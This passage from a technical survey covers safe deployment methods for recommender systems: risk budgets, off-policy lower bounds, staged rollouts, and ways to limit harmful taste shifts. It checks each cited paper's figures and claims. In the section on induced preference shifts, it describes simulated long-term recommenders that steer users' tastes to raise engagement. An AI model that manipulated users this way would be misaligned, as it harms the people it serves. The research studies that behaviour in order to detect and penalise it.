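where s is the average relative change in β when one case in the data is replaced by another. With ε = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the limit is about 6%. The proof also requires each policy to give a positive probability to every item that the others might show, so a fixed rule can't serve as the safe policy. If the mix of listeners changes, the company may have to recalibrate.

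The weights become much harder to calculate after several updates, because the log contains visits from policies that depended on earlier results. The exact method considers every order in which the visits could have occurred, and even 20 visits have more than two billion billion possible orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the old visits as if they came from one mixture of all past policies, but their proof does not cover this approximation.

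### When a harm limit improves results

Two experiments by Prinster and colleagues show how a risk budget can affect learning, though they did not test a recommender. In one, an algorithm chose which records to add to its training data, and an artificial rule put some of them off limits. The method kept violations to the 20% target on three datasets while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the limit.

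In the other experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Budgets above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

A recommender would get the same benefit only if harmful items also earned little reward, which is not true of explicit playlists that children often stream. Budgets above 60% are also far looser than a company would accept for most harms.

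### From average risk to a single run

A limit on average risk can still leave a company with a harmful policy. Suppose calibration produces a policy with a 2% risk half the time and one with an 8% risk the other half, depending on which visits are in the log. The average risk meets a 5% budget, but the company has an even chance of getting a policy that exceeds the budget by three percentage points.

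*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the risk of the chosen policy itself below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. After each update, the learner offers a fixed number of versions of its policy, some more cautious than others. The method estimates each version's risk, adds a safety margin, and allows the versions whose total is within ε. If none passes, the service uses a policy already known to be safe.

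The margin has to cover all the versions at once. Otherwise, the company could pick the one whose risk the data happened to underestimate most. Suppose the budget is 5%, three versions have estimated risks of 2%, 3.5% and 4.5%, and the margin is 1 percentage point. The first two pass, and the company may choose whichever has the higher expected reward.

To calculate the margin, Guo and colleagues simulate errors in the risk estimates.

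1. They multiply each visit's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same random numbers for every version.
2. They add up the contributions for each version and record the largest total.
3. They repeat this many times and set the margin so that a share 1 − δ of the recorded totals are no larger.

They avoid the more common approach of resampling the visits themselves, because it would break the link between past results and later policies.

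Guo and colleagues also replace Prinster and colleagues' approximation of the weights. They build a square table with a row for each policy and a column for each visit, including an imaginary next visit. Each entry is the probability that the policy would make the choice recorded for that visit. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds to 1, and the row for the new policy gives the weights. In a test involving breast cancer, these estimates varied less and had less bias than estimates that weighted each visit separately.

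The new guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the budget falls to at most δ as the log grows without limit, but the theorem does not bound it for the first few weeks, when the learner has the least data. The theorem also assumes that every item keeps some minimum probability and that the policies gradually settle around a fixed one. If a recommender keeps adding new items, its policies might never settle. δ applies to each update separately, so with δ = 0.1 and daily updates, the service could exceed its budget on about 36 days a year.

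Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, none of them a recommender.

| Task | Harm | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% |
| Stock selection | Probability of choosing the worst stock | 10% | 10% |
| Safety questions for a language model | Share of answered questions that it gets wrong | 10% | 20% |

The method met its targets on all three tests and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. A stricter filter can always achieve low risk, so low risk alone is not evidence of a better method. The language-model test used a fixed series of models, so past results did not affect later policies.

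A further test, on medical answers, gives a better idea of how much stricter a method must be to provide the stronger guarantee, although this test did not involve a changing policy either. Prinster and colleagues' method was less strict but did not keep the share of false claims within the target as reliably as the high-probability goal required. An older method, Learn then Test, met that goal but was much stricter than Guo and colleagues' method. Learn then Test also assumes independent data from a fixed distribution, which a learning recommender does not provide.

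## Harm that appears later or through changed preferences

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a recommendation does not affect later visits. If it does, each recommendation in a sequence can pass its safety check even though the sequence as a whole causes harm.

A recommendation may cause harm that appears only later. Suppose that energetic playlists after midnight make listeners lose sleep, and that some of them cancel their subscriptions three months later. That night, they stream the playlist and don't press the "don't recommend this" button, so the log records a success. A threshold calibrated on that log limits how often listeners press the button, but it doesn't limit cancellations.

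Recommendations may also change what the user wants. Say the music service rates playlists for aggression from 0 to 100, and a listener flags anything more than 10 points above their current taste. The learner always picks a playlist 8 points above that taste, and each playlist raises the taste by 4. After ten playlists, the taste has risen by 40 points without a flag, although the listener would have flagged the tenth playlist on the first visit. Comparing the learner with the baseline doesn't reveal the change either, because the baseline copies the listener's last 90 days of listening and now picks aggressive playlists too.

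### How recommendations move tastes

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that never recommends harmful items. Users can still find such items elsewhere, and the recommendations affect how much they want to.

Each user and each item has a profile, which is a list of numbers. An item's score for a user is e^(user profile · item profile), so it is high when the two profiles point in similar directions. If the recommended items have a total score of S, the user clicks one of them with probability S/(S + c), where c sets how easily users ignore recommendations. Otherwise, the user picks from everything on or off the platform, in proportion to the scores. This gives

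harm probability = (1 − click probability) × (score of harmful items / score of all items).

The platform maximises the click probability minus λ times the harm probability. After each choice, the user's profile moves towards the chosen item:

new profile = β × inherent profile + α × item profile + (1 − α − β) × current profile.

A larger α gives the item more influence, while β pulls users back towards their inherent tastes. The model tracks the average movement and evaluates each policy at the point where the profile settles.

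If users' preferences never changed, the penalty on harm would not affect which policy is best. A user who clicks a recommendation does not choose something harmful instead, so the policy with the most clicks also causes the least harm, whatever the value of λ. Suppose listeners who ignore the recommendation choose something harmful 30% of the time. If 75% of listeners click an aggressive playlist, the probability of harm is 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%. If two-thirds click a calm playlist, it is 10%.

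Suppose months of the aggressive playlist raise the harmful share from 30% to 50%, months of the calm one lower it to 20%, and click rates stay the same. The harm probability becomes 12.5% for the aggressive playlist and 6.7% for the calm one, so the calm playlist is better once λ exceeds about 1.4. A policy that treats tastes as fixed still picks the aggressive playlist at any λ.

Updating the profile and choosing again doesn't solve this. Chee and colleagues analyse a method that alternates between finding the best policy for the user's current tastes and calculating how that policy would change them. Each choice still treats tastes as fixed, so λ never affects the choice. In their example, the user slightly prefers one of two harmless items, but that item closely resembles a harmful one. The method keeps recommending the preferred item, which draws the user towards the harmful one. They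 prove that the method can fall short of the best policy by any amount, though only because the proof lets λ grow without limit.

The researchers' own method calculates how a small change in the policy's probabilities would shift the settled profile, then adjusts the probabilities to increase clicks and reduce harm at that profile. It may stop at a policy that is not the best, so they run it from several starting points.

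The proof that the profile settles at a single point requires the profile vectors to be short. Chee and colleagues claim that rescaling can always meet this condition, but rescaling doesn't change the product of the user and item vectors' lengths. In their tests, with 100 films and 12 features, that product would have to be below about 0.0004, making users almost indifferent between films. The profiles still settled in all their simulations.

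### Results by film genre

The tests used profiles fitted to MovieLens ratings, with 100 films and 100 users per genre. A film counted as harmful if the film database IMDb rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The platform recommended one film at a time, and λ was 100. The table gives the average click and harm probabilities once tastes had settled.

| Genre | Anticipates movement | Alternating method | Treats tastes as fixed | Random recommendations |
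|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0% / 5.5% | 77.4% / 7.0% | 77.8% / 7.1% | 48.7% / 16.2% |
| Adventure | 67.6% / 4.1% | 66.6% / 4.5% | 64.5% / 4.8% | 30.3% / 9.5% |
| Comedy | 71.7% / 4.5% | 68.4% / 5.4% | 64.5% / 6.2% | 30.6% / 11.6% |
| Fantasy | 64.9% / 3.4% | 66.2% / 3.4% | 60.3% / 4.0% | 22.3% / 8.2% |
| Sci-fi | 81.2% / 3.7% | 74.2% / 5.5% | 74.9% / 5.4% | 38.5% / 12.9% |

The policy that anticipates changes in taste caused 15% to 31% less harm than the one that treats tastes as fixed, and it also got more clicks. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is in the combined objective, relative to random recommendations. In fantasy, the alternating method got more clicks, contrary to the paper's claim of more clicks and less harm than every competitor in all five genres.

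Raising λ barely changed clicks or harm, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from predicting how tastes would move rather than from the penalty. The result also depends on how strongly harmful films move users' tastes. In the main tests, a harmful film moved tastes half as much as a harmless one. As Chee and colleagues increased that influence, their method lost its advantage over the alternating one.

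### Comparing a predicted shift with safe ones

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, address a broader problem, in which nobody has labelled any item as harmful. Maximising engagement over many visits rewards a learner for making users easier to satisfy. They propose that a company predict how a policy would change users' preferences before deploying it.

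1. A model learns from logs of what users saw and chose. Given a user's history, it estimates the user's current tastes.
2. An assumed choice rule turns those tastes into a probability for each available item. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.
3. The new policy makes recommendations to a simulated user. The model draws a choice, adds it to the history and estimates the tastes again.
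4. The company repeats this many times and averages the results.

The next step is to compare the predicted tastes with ones that the company regards as safe. Carroll and colleagues suggest two standards: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would develop with a random recommender. The distance between the policy and a standard is

Σ (value of the chosen item under the new tastes − value of the same item under the safe tastes).

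If a listener has come to value an aggressive playlist at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 after random recommendations, that item adds 0.7 to the distance. Subtracting the distances from the learner's objective rewards the learner for choosing items the user would also have valued without the shift.

The test used simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users became more predictable near two points, so a recommender could raise engagement by steering them there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a long-term learner would manipulate tastes. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each set of tastes, for learners trained with access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

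| Learner | New tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term learner produced the most engagement by recommending items that had no value to users by their initial tastes. Even the short-term learner, which did not plan ahead, shifted users' tastes somewhat. The penalty kept the long-term learner much closer to both standards but reduced its engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company probably would not consider it so.

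A real company would have to rely on the learned model. Two long-term learners were trained on simulated users from that model. Their true totals across the three columns were 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it, while the model estimated 15.2 and 7.2. The model ranked the two correctly but gave the manipulative learner, the one without the penalty, more than twice its true total. A company that approved every policy above a fixed score could therefore approve a manipulative one.

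### Who decides which shifts are safe

The proposal leaves this decision to the system's designers, and both standards involve a judgement about which changes are good. Measuring from initial tastes, a standard Carroll and colleagues call very crude, penalises the service for introducing a pop fan to jazz. The random recommender is meant to approximate how tastes would change if users could see everything and choose freely. But random recommendations reflect the catalogue, which the company controls. If 60% of its playlists were aggressive, random recommendations could shift users towards aggression, and the standard would treat that shift as natural.

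The method will also penalise some harmless policies, because no list of safe shifts can be complete. The company that sets the penalty's strength earns money from engagement, so it has a reason to keep the penalty weak. Listeners could set the strength instead, but their answers can depend on when the company asks. Someone who now loves aggressive music may approve of the change in their taste because their taste has changed, while a year earlier they could not have known what they would come to enjoy.

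The existing recommender is a poor standard if it already causes harmful shifts. Suppose the 90-day rule has raised a listener's share of aggressive music from 20% to 60% over two years. If the company treats the baseline's effect as safe, a learner that keeps the share at 60% passes. Using the listener's tastes at the start of the trial as the standard has the same flaw, because the penalty then discourages the learner from returning the share to 20%. A similar problem arises when a performance constraint protects a harmful baseline, but here the baseline has also changed the users' tastes.

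Carroll and colleagues partly address this problem with two more models. The second model uses a user's history to estimate their tastes when they first used the service, and the third simulates how those tastes would have developed under another policy from the start. In simulations, this reconstruction was somewhat less accurate than the forward predictions. It also requires the user's early history, which a 90-day log would not contain.

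### When suppressed content returns

Penalties can also wear off. Suppose the music service demotes a playlist after complaints and lets the penalty shrink by 2% a day. After 200 days without complaints, less than 2% of the penalty is left, and the playlist can spread as it did before. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, calls this "replay" and proposes a three-phase test for it. The system shows an item and lets it spread, withdraws it for a fixed period, then shows it again under the same visible starting conditions.

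The paper proves that the item's spread has the same probability distribution both times under four assumptions:

- the policy does not change between the two showings
- the policy's internal memory starts afresh each time
- the visible starting conditions are the same
- the environment's response to a given visible state and action does not depend on what happened earlier.

The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, since they amount to running the same random process twice. A real learner can keep what it learned from the first episode, so the theorem does not show that penalties fail in practice. Replay decreases only if the policy acts differently the second time or the platform responds differently to the same action.

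Hiremath chooses to change the platform's response. The platform keeps two records for each region, such as a topic or a group of users. One is a trace of recent harm that fades, and the other is a "scar" that grows whenever the trace exceeds a threshold and then remains. The platform multiplies the usual probability of reaching each region by

e^(−w₁ × trace − w₂ × scar),

subject to a minimum, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With w₂ = 2, as in the experiments, and no recent harm, a scar of 0.5 reduces a region's weight to 37%. If two topics would otherwise get equal exposure, the scarred one gets 27%.

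The experiments simulated content spreading through random networks. The learner chose how aggressively to introduce an item, and a harm signal arrived 50 steps after the item reached a sensitive part of the network. The two showings lasted 500 steps each, with 200 steps between them. The table gives results for networks of 250 nodes, averaged over 10 networks with 20 episodes each.

| Method | Peak reach, second showing relative to first | Reward in the second showing, relative to the reward-only learner |
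|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 | 100% |
| Penalty for delayed harm | 1.01 | 96% |
| Learner sees the harm records, exposure unchanged | 0.98 | 96% |
| Blocking of risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| Changed exposure | 0.33 | 82% |
| Changed exposure, switched off for the second showing | 0.91 | 82% |

Changing exposure reduced the peak by two-thirds, and switching the change off restored most of it, which is good evidence that the exposure rule caused the reduction. A version whose scars slowly faded had a ratio of 0.38, so the restriction doesn't have to be permanent.

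However, the ratio can be misleading, because a policy that keeps the item from spreading on both occasions gets a ratio of 1, the same as one that lets it spread both times. The theorem also predicts a ratio of about 1 for a fixed rule that blocks risky actions, but the reported ratio is 0.78, and the paper does not explain the difference. Hiremath attributes the lost reward to the changed exposure, but the reward stayed at 82% when that change was turned off. The work is a single-author preprint with an unfinished entry in its reference list, so these figures need independent confirmation.

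In a recommender, the platform's response is a choice about what to show, so the proposal amounts to a second filter with a long memory. Mistakes therefore persist as well. If the harm signal is biased against one group's music, the scar keeps reducing that music's exposure after the complaints stop. Hiremath recommends logging which regions receive blame and letting staff reverse the restrictions.

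### What the methods have to predict

None of the three papers tested its method on real users, and each method depends on something that a company would find hard to measure.

Chee and colleagues' method requires knowing how far each item moves a user's tastes and what users choose away from the platform. They set by hand how strongly items move tastes. Their profiles of users' film tastes came from real ratings but had a typical error of 1.4 to 1.9 stars on a five-star scale, so they described even current tastes poorly.

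The method of Carroll and colleagues requires a choice rule and a forecast of tastes under a policy that the company has never run. The company can compare predicted choices with real ones, and in the simulations a wrong choice rule led to worse predictions. But different tastes can lead to the same choices, so accurate predictions of clicks do not prove that the estimated tastes are right. The training data were also unusually helpful, because half of the simulated histories came from a recommender that behaved like the random one 80% of the time, whereas the log of a fixed baseline contains no random recommendations.

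Hiremath avoids predicting tastes, but the platform must work out which earlier exposure caused a delayed harm. The simulation calculated the harm signal directly from the sensitive nodes that the item had reached 50 steps earlier. A music service that loses a subscriber after three months would have to decide which of perhaps several hundred playlists caused the loss.

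## Tests on logged data before deployment, and loosening in stages

A company can also test a learned policy as a whole before any user sees its recommendations. It tests each new version once on the existing system's log, and a version that passes then serves users without a filter. The test requires off-policy evaluation because a different policy produced the log. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes periodic deployment after a successful evaluation on held-out data as common practice in industry.

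### From an estimate to a lower bound

Suppose the music service has a log of 10,000 visits by the evening listeners who like jazz. The baseline policy is partly random and shows the usual playlist with probability 0.955 and jazz with probability 0.005. In the log, the usual playlist appears 9,550 times and leads to 4,775 streams, while jazz appears 50 times and leads to 30. The learner proposes a policy that shows the usual playlist on half of visits and jazz on the other half.

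Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) multiplies each recorded reward by the item's likelihood ratio. Each jazz stream counts as 0.5/0.005 = 100 streams, and each stream of the usual playlist as 0.5/0.955 ≈ 0.524. The other playlists count for nothing because the new policy never shows them. The estimated reward is

(30 × 100 + 4,775 × 0.524) / 10,000 ≈ 0.55.

This estimate happens to be correct, but more than half of it comes from 50 visits. With 25 jazz streams instead of 30, it would be 0.50, and with 20 it would be 0.45.

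Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn such an estimate into a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If every visit has the same cap c, the bound is

average − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of visits. The average and variance are those of the weighted rewards, after the method reduces any value above c to c. The first deduction allows for ordinary variation, and the second for large values that may be over-represented by chance. With δ = 0.05 and c = 100, the deductions are 0.148 and 0.086, which leaves a lower bound of 0.316.

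The service therefore can't yet show that the new policy meets a floor of 0.45. If the averages stayed the same, it would need about 37,000 visits to show this, and about 120,000 to show that the policy is at least as good as the baseline. If the propensity for jazz were 0.0005, the 120,000 would rise to about 1.2 million. A rarely shown item loosens the bound because each of its streams has a large weight, which increases both the variance and the highest possible value.

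Capping the weighted rewards can only lower their expected value, so the lower bound remains valid. Suppose jazz has a propensity of 0.0005 and earns 3 streams from 5 showings in 10,000 visits. Each stream has a weight of 1,000, and without a cap below that, the bound is about −0.78, which is useless because rewards can't be negative. A cap of 1 raises the bound to 0.24, but only by giving jazz almost no credit. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to.

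The weights grow much faster when a policy makes a series of linked decisions, because the ratios multiply. Thomas and colleagues tested the capped bound on 100,000 runs of a control problem with 20 decisions each. True performance had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average estimate was 0.191. The largest weighted result in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. The capped bound gave 0.154, while two older bounds that depend on the largest possible value gave −129,703 and −5,831,000.

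They also used a simulator built from the data of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times for each user. The existing policy had a click rate of about 0.38% per advertisement, and the new one about 0.43%. They needed 2 million series of 20 decisions to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. Even then, the guaranteed improvement was less than 1%, although the true improvement was about 12%. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such bounds require too much data for fields like robotics, where data are scarce.

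### When the new policy takes over

Jagerman and colleagues build these bounds into the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA). At the start, the baseline serves every user, and SEA trains a new policy on the resulting log. After each visit, SEA calculates a confidence interval for each policy's expected reward. It deploys the new policy once that policy's lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound.

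Suppose the interval for the music service's baseline runs from 0.49 to 0.51. A new policy with an estimated reward of 0.55 replaces the baseline if its margin of error is 0.03, because its lower bound is then 0.52. With a margin of 0.05, its lower bound is only 0.50, so it is not deployed yet. Once the new policy is deployed, the log records its choices, including ones the baseline rarely made, and the next version must outperform the new policy to replace it.

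SEA requires a new policy to perform at least as well as the one in service, but its guarantee is weaker than CLUCB's. With δ = 0.05, the theorem gives a probability of at least 90% that SEA doesn't deploy a worse policy at a given time. This guarantee does not cover all the checks in a long run together. SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same visits, so it may overestimate the performance of the policy it selects.

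SEA is faster than CLUCB because it updates its policy by a small step after each visit and keeps running sums for the bounds, whereas CLUCB solves an optimisation problem for every choice. Jagerman and colleagues left CLUCB out of their experiments because it was too slow for their datasets, one of which had 62,060 features.

In their ranking experiments, simulated users clicked on the top ten search results. The baseline ranker had learned from only 0.1% of the training data, so it had plenty of room to improve. The table gives the final rankers' quality scores after 10 million visits on two of the three datasets. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give more weight to relevant results near the top.

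| Dataset and method | Perfect clicks | Clicks biased by position | Nearly random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K: SEA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| MSLR-WEB10K: learning only from the baseline's log | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MSLR-WEB10K: online learning without a safety check | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Istella-s: SEA | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Istella-s: learning only from the baseline's log | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
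| Istella-s: online learning without a safety check | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

When clicks were informative, SEA did about as well as the unrestricted learner and avoided the unrestricted learner's early losses. SEA stayed with the baseline when clicks were nearly random. This avoided a loss on Istella-s, where the unrestricted learner ended up below the baseline, but missed an improvement from 0.32 to 0.40 on MSLR-WEB10K.

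Jagerman and colleagues also tried a version that compares the two estimates without confidence bounds. This version replaced the baseline sooner. On MSLR-WEB10K with perfect clicks, its total gain over the baseline after 100,000 visits was about twice SEA's. It never performed unsafely in the tests, but the simulation gave the learners the correct propensities, and the weak baseline made real improvements easy to find. A company with a good baseline and uncertain propensities has more reason to keep the bounds.

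### Learning a ranking from clicks

In the BubbleRank example, users look at the first of two positions 90% of the time and the second 50%. An item in second place that gets clicks on 10% of visits would be relevant to 0.1/0.5 = 20% of users. Counterfactual learning to rank uses this kind of correction to train a new ranker from old clicks. It weights individual items by their exposure, the probability that a user looks at them, rather than whole lists, because any one order of a list may be too rare to evaluate.

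*Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) adds a penalty for moving exposure away from the existing ranking. The learner maximises

estimated clicks − √(Z/N × (1 − δ)/δ × D),

where Z is the total exposure on the page and N is the number of logged visits. To calculate D, the method divides the square of each item's new share of exposure by its old share, and adds up the results. D is 1 if the shares stay the same.

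On a page with two items in a fixed order, Z is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and swapping the items raises D from 1 to about 1.36. With δ = 0.05 and 100 logged visits, the swap increases the penalty by about 0.085 clicks per visit, so the learner makes the swap only if the estimated gain is larger than that. After 10,000 visits, the gain only has to exceed about 0.0085. The ranker therefore stays close to the existing one when data are scarce and moves away from it as data accumulate.

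*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a thesis that covers this method, reports that the method needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions than ordinary IPS to match the production system. If IPS needed a million interactions, the safer method would need 30,000 to 110,000.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the ranker's true performance is no lower than the penalised estimate, provided users click as the model assumes. In the original version, the probability of a click is the position's exposure multiplied by the item's relevance. This assumption fails if users click the first item because they trust the system. Suppose an irrelevant item in first place gets clicks on 10% of visits for this reason. The correction, which divides by the position's exposure of 0.9, would estimate the item's relevance at about 11%.

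Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, extend the guarantee to a model that includes this trust:

click probability = αₖ × relevance + βₖ,

where αₖ and βₖ depend only on the position k. They also extend it to doubly robust estimation, which predicts relevance with a model and uses the clicks to correct the prediction. The guarantee still assumes that neighbouring items don't affect a click. That would be wrong for users who stop reading at the first attractive result, as in one of the click models in the BubbleRank tests.

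Their other method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), makes no assumption about how users click. It adapts a reinforcement learning technique that stops rewarding a policy for making a good action more likely once that action is, for example, 20% more likely than before. PRPO similarly removes the incentive to place an item much higher than a safe ranking would. This limits how far the new ranker's performance can fall on standard ranking measures.

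In experiments, both new methods outperformed the earlier safe method. When the simulated users behaved in unexpected ways, the doubly robust version sometimes did serious damage, while PRPO prevented any notable loss even under deliberately hostile conditions. The PRPO safety that Gupta and colleagues call unconditional is a limit on the size of the loss, and it covers only what the ranking measure captures.

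### Items that the log has never shown

A service that keeps adding songs or films has no log of how users respond to the new ones. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) study the case where the existing policy can choose only known items. They define novelty as the share of recommendations that go to new items, and look for a policy that increases novelty without losing too much reward.

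Their first method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), maximises the policy's estimated value subject to

probability(true value > C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C is a threshold such as 95% of the existing policy's value. To enforce this, it requires the lower bound from Thomas and colleagues to exceed C, and trains the policy as follows.

1. It divides the log into two halves.
2. On the first half, it adjusts the policy to increase the estimated value plus λ × the average of (reward × ln(probability of the logged item)). The added term encourages the policy to repeat logged choices that earned a reward.
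3. On the second half, it calculates the lower bound.
4. It changes λ to max(λ − η × (lower bound − C), 0), where η sets the step size. If the bound is below C, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. If the bound is above C, λ falls.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for a total of 10,000 updates in the experiments.

The method splits the log because the bound is valid only if the policy does not depend on the data used to check it. The split does not make the policy fully independent of that data, because each change in λ depends on the second half of the log and affects the next policy.

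New items have no logged rewards, so the lower bound counts their reward as zero. If a policy shows new films on a share s of visits and earns v times the existing policy's reward on the other visits, the bound can be no higher than about (1 − s) × v times the existing policy's value. If the bound must reach 95% of that value, a policy that only matches the existing one on known films can show new films on at most 5% of visits. A policy that earns 10% more on known films can show new ones on up to about 14% of visits. The allowance for chance reduces both figures.

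### The MovieLens test

Kiyohara and colleagues built a simulation from a million MovieLens film ratings, with 800 known films and 200 new ones. They fitted a neural network to the ratings and treated its predictions as each film's true probability of a positive response. They generated logs of 500,000 recommendations from seven existing policies, some worse than random and others close to the best possible. They ran the test 30 times with each policy, setting the threshold at 95% of that policy's value.

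Safe OPG never fell below the threshold in the 210 runs. An ordinary learner that used its reward model's estimates unadjusted fell below it in all 60 runs with the two best existing policies, because it overestimated the new films. Another learner, which lowered its estimates for uncertain films, fell below the threshold in 17 of 30 runs with one poor policy and 19 of 30 with another, because it relied too heavily on films that the log covered.

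Off-policy estimates would not have reliably caught the unsafe policies from these two learners. All of them passed the test using the reward model's own estimate. With IPS, 10% of the unsafe policies from one learner and 32% from the other passed, while 78% and 42% of the safe ones failed. The paper defines the two kinds of error inconsistently, so these figures follow its discussion. The results suggest that the comparison without bounds, which worked for Jagerman and colleagues, is much riskier when a policy can choose items with no history.

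Safe OPG was so cautious that, with most of the existing policies, it hardly chose any new films, even where the existing policy was worse than random.

### Spending the margin from earlier deployments

Kiyohara and colleagues' second method, DEPSUE, deploys a series of policies and lets later ones use the surplus that earlier ones earned. The first policy has to meet the same condition as in Safe OPG. For deployment k, the condition is

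lower bound for the new policy + Σ (average reward of each earlier deployment) > k × C.

Suppose the music service's baseline reward is 0.5, so C is 0.475. If the first deployment earns 0.51, it leaves a margin of 0.035, and the second policy needs a lower bound of only 0.44. If the second then earns 0.50, the third needs only 0.415. This resembles the running performance budget, but the service updates it a few times instead of on every visit. Each deployment also produces data on any new items it showed, so the next lower bound can take their rewards into account.

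The condition gives each deployment equal weight, regardless of how many visits it serves. If the first policy earned 0.51 per visit on 100,000 visits and the second earned 0.44 on a million, the average per visit would be about 0.446, well below C. The experiments avoided this problem by dividing the same total number of visits equally among the deployments.

The next table gives the results of the MovieLens test. The first figure in each cell is the policy's average value relative to that of the existing policy, and the second is the number of runs, out of 30, in which new films made up more than 10% of recommendations. A single deployment is the same as Safe OPG.

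| Existing policy's value, as a share of the best possible | One deployment | Two deployments | Five deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.037 / 0 | 1.141 / 4 | 1.254 / 15 |
| 69% | 1.063 / 1 | 1.145 / 8 | 1.201 / 15 |
| 76% | 1.074 / 28 | 1.102 / 21 | 1.104 / 27 |
| 82% (random choice) | 1.011 / 1 | 1.011 / 30 | 1.015 / 29 |
| 87% | 0.982 / 0 | 0.969 / 13 | 0.972 / 16 |
| 91% | 0.981 / 0 | 0.972 / 0 | 0.978 / 1 |
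| 94% | 0.982 / 0 | 0.982 / 0 | 0.982 / 0 |

With one or two deployments, no run fell below the threshold. With five deployments, 5 of the 210 runs did, each using one of the three best existing policies, contrary to the main text's claim that DEPSUE always satisfies the constraint. The lowest value in those runs was 93.6% of the existing policy's, only slightly below the threshold.

Extra deployments helped most when the existing policy was poor, because improvements on known films built up a large margin. The ordinary learner still did better in those cases. With the worst existing policy, it raised the value by 41.5% without any violations, while five deployments of DEPSUE raised it by 25.4%. With the two best existing policies, DEPSUE lost 2% to 3% of the value and almost never reached 10% new films, so a company would have gained little from replacing those policies.

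### A separate test with document labels

Kiyohara and colleagues' other experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of documents with topic labels. The policy picked a label for each document from 8,000 known labels and 2,000 new ones. A correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The comparison included a simple rule that follows the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. Each cell in this table gives the value relative to the existing policy, followed by novelty.

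| Method | Poor existing policy | Medium | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 0.837 / 16.7% | 0.674 / 12.3% | 0.563 / 13.1% |
| Fixed 5% exploration | 0.992 / 5.0% | 0.984 / 5.0% | 0.978 / 5.0% |
| One deployment | 1.094 / 9.1% | 1.099 / 3.2% | 1.038 / 1.1% |
| Two deployments | 1.057 / 10.0% | 1.087 / 3.6% | 1.030 / 1.1% |
| Five deployments | 1.032 / 10.8% | 1.010 / 6.7% | 0.968 / 2.4% |

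The ordinary learner fell below the threshold in every run. DEPSUE fell below it only with five deployments and the near-optimal policy, in 2 of 30 runs. Adding deployments raised novelty but lowered value, because the later policies used the margin on labels with uncertain rewards.

With the near-optimal policy, the fixed 5% rule had no violations and achieved higher value than five DEPSUE deployments and more than twice their novelty. With the poor and medium policies, five DEPSUE deployments achieved higher value and novelty than the fixed rule. A company with a strong baseline may therefore do better to set aside a small, fixed share of visits for new items.

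### Apprentice mode and staged releases

Microsoft built a gradual start into Personalizer, a cloud service that chose which item an app should show. In apprentice mode, users saw only what the app's existing logic chose, while a model learned to imitate those choices. Microsoft's *Configure learning behavior* advises customers to switch to online mode, which shows users the model's own choices, once the model matches the existing logic about 75% to 85% of the time.

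This uses the replication rate as an entry test. A high rate shows that the model has learned something sensible from the data, but not that it will perform well. A model with an 80% match differs from the baseline on one recommendation in five, and the match rate doesn't show whether those differences are improvements. Apprentice mode also logged the rewards of the existing logic, so customers could compare the model's rewards with them after the switch.

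Microsoft used Personalizer in its Xbox and Windows businesses and recommended it for choices among 50 or fewer items. According to its *Personalizer documentation*, Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service to retire on 1 October 2026, so it should no longer be running.

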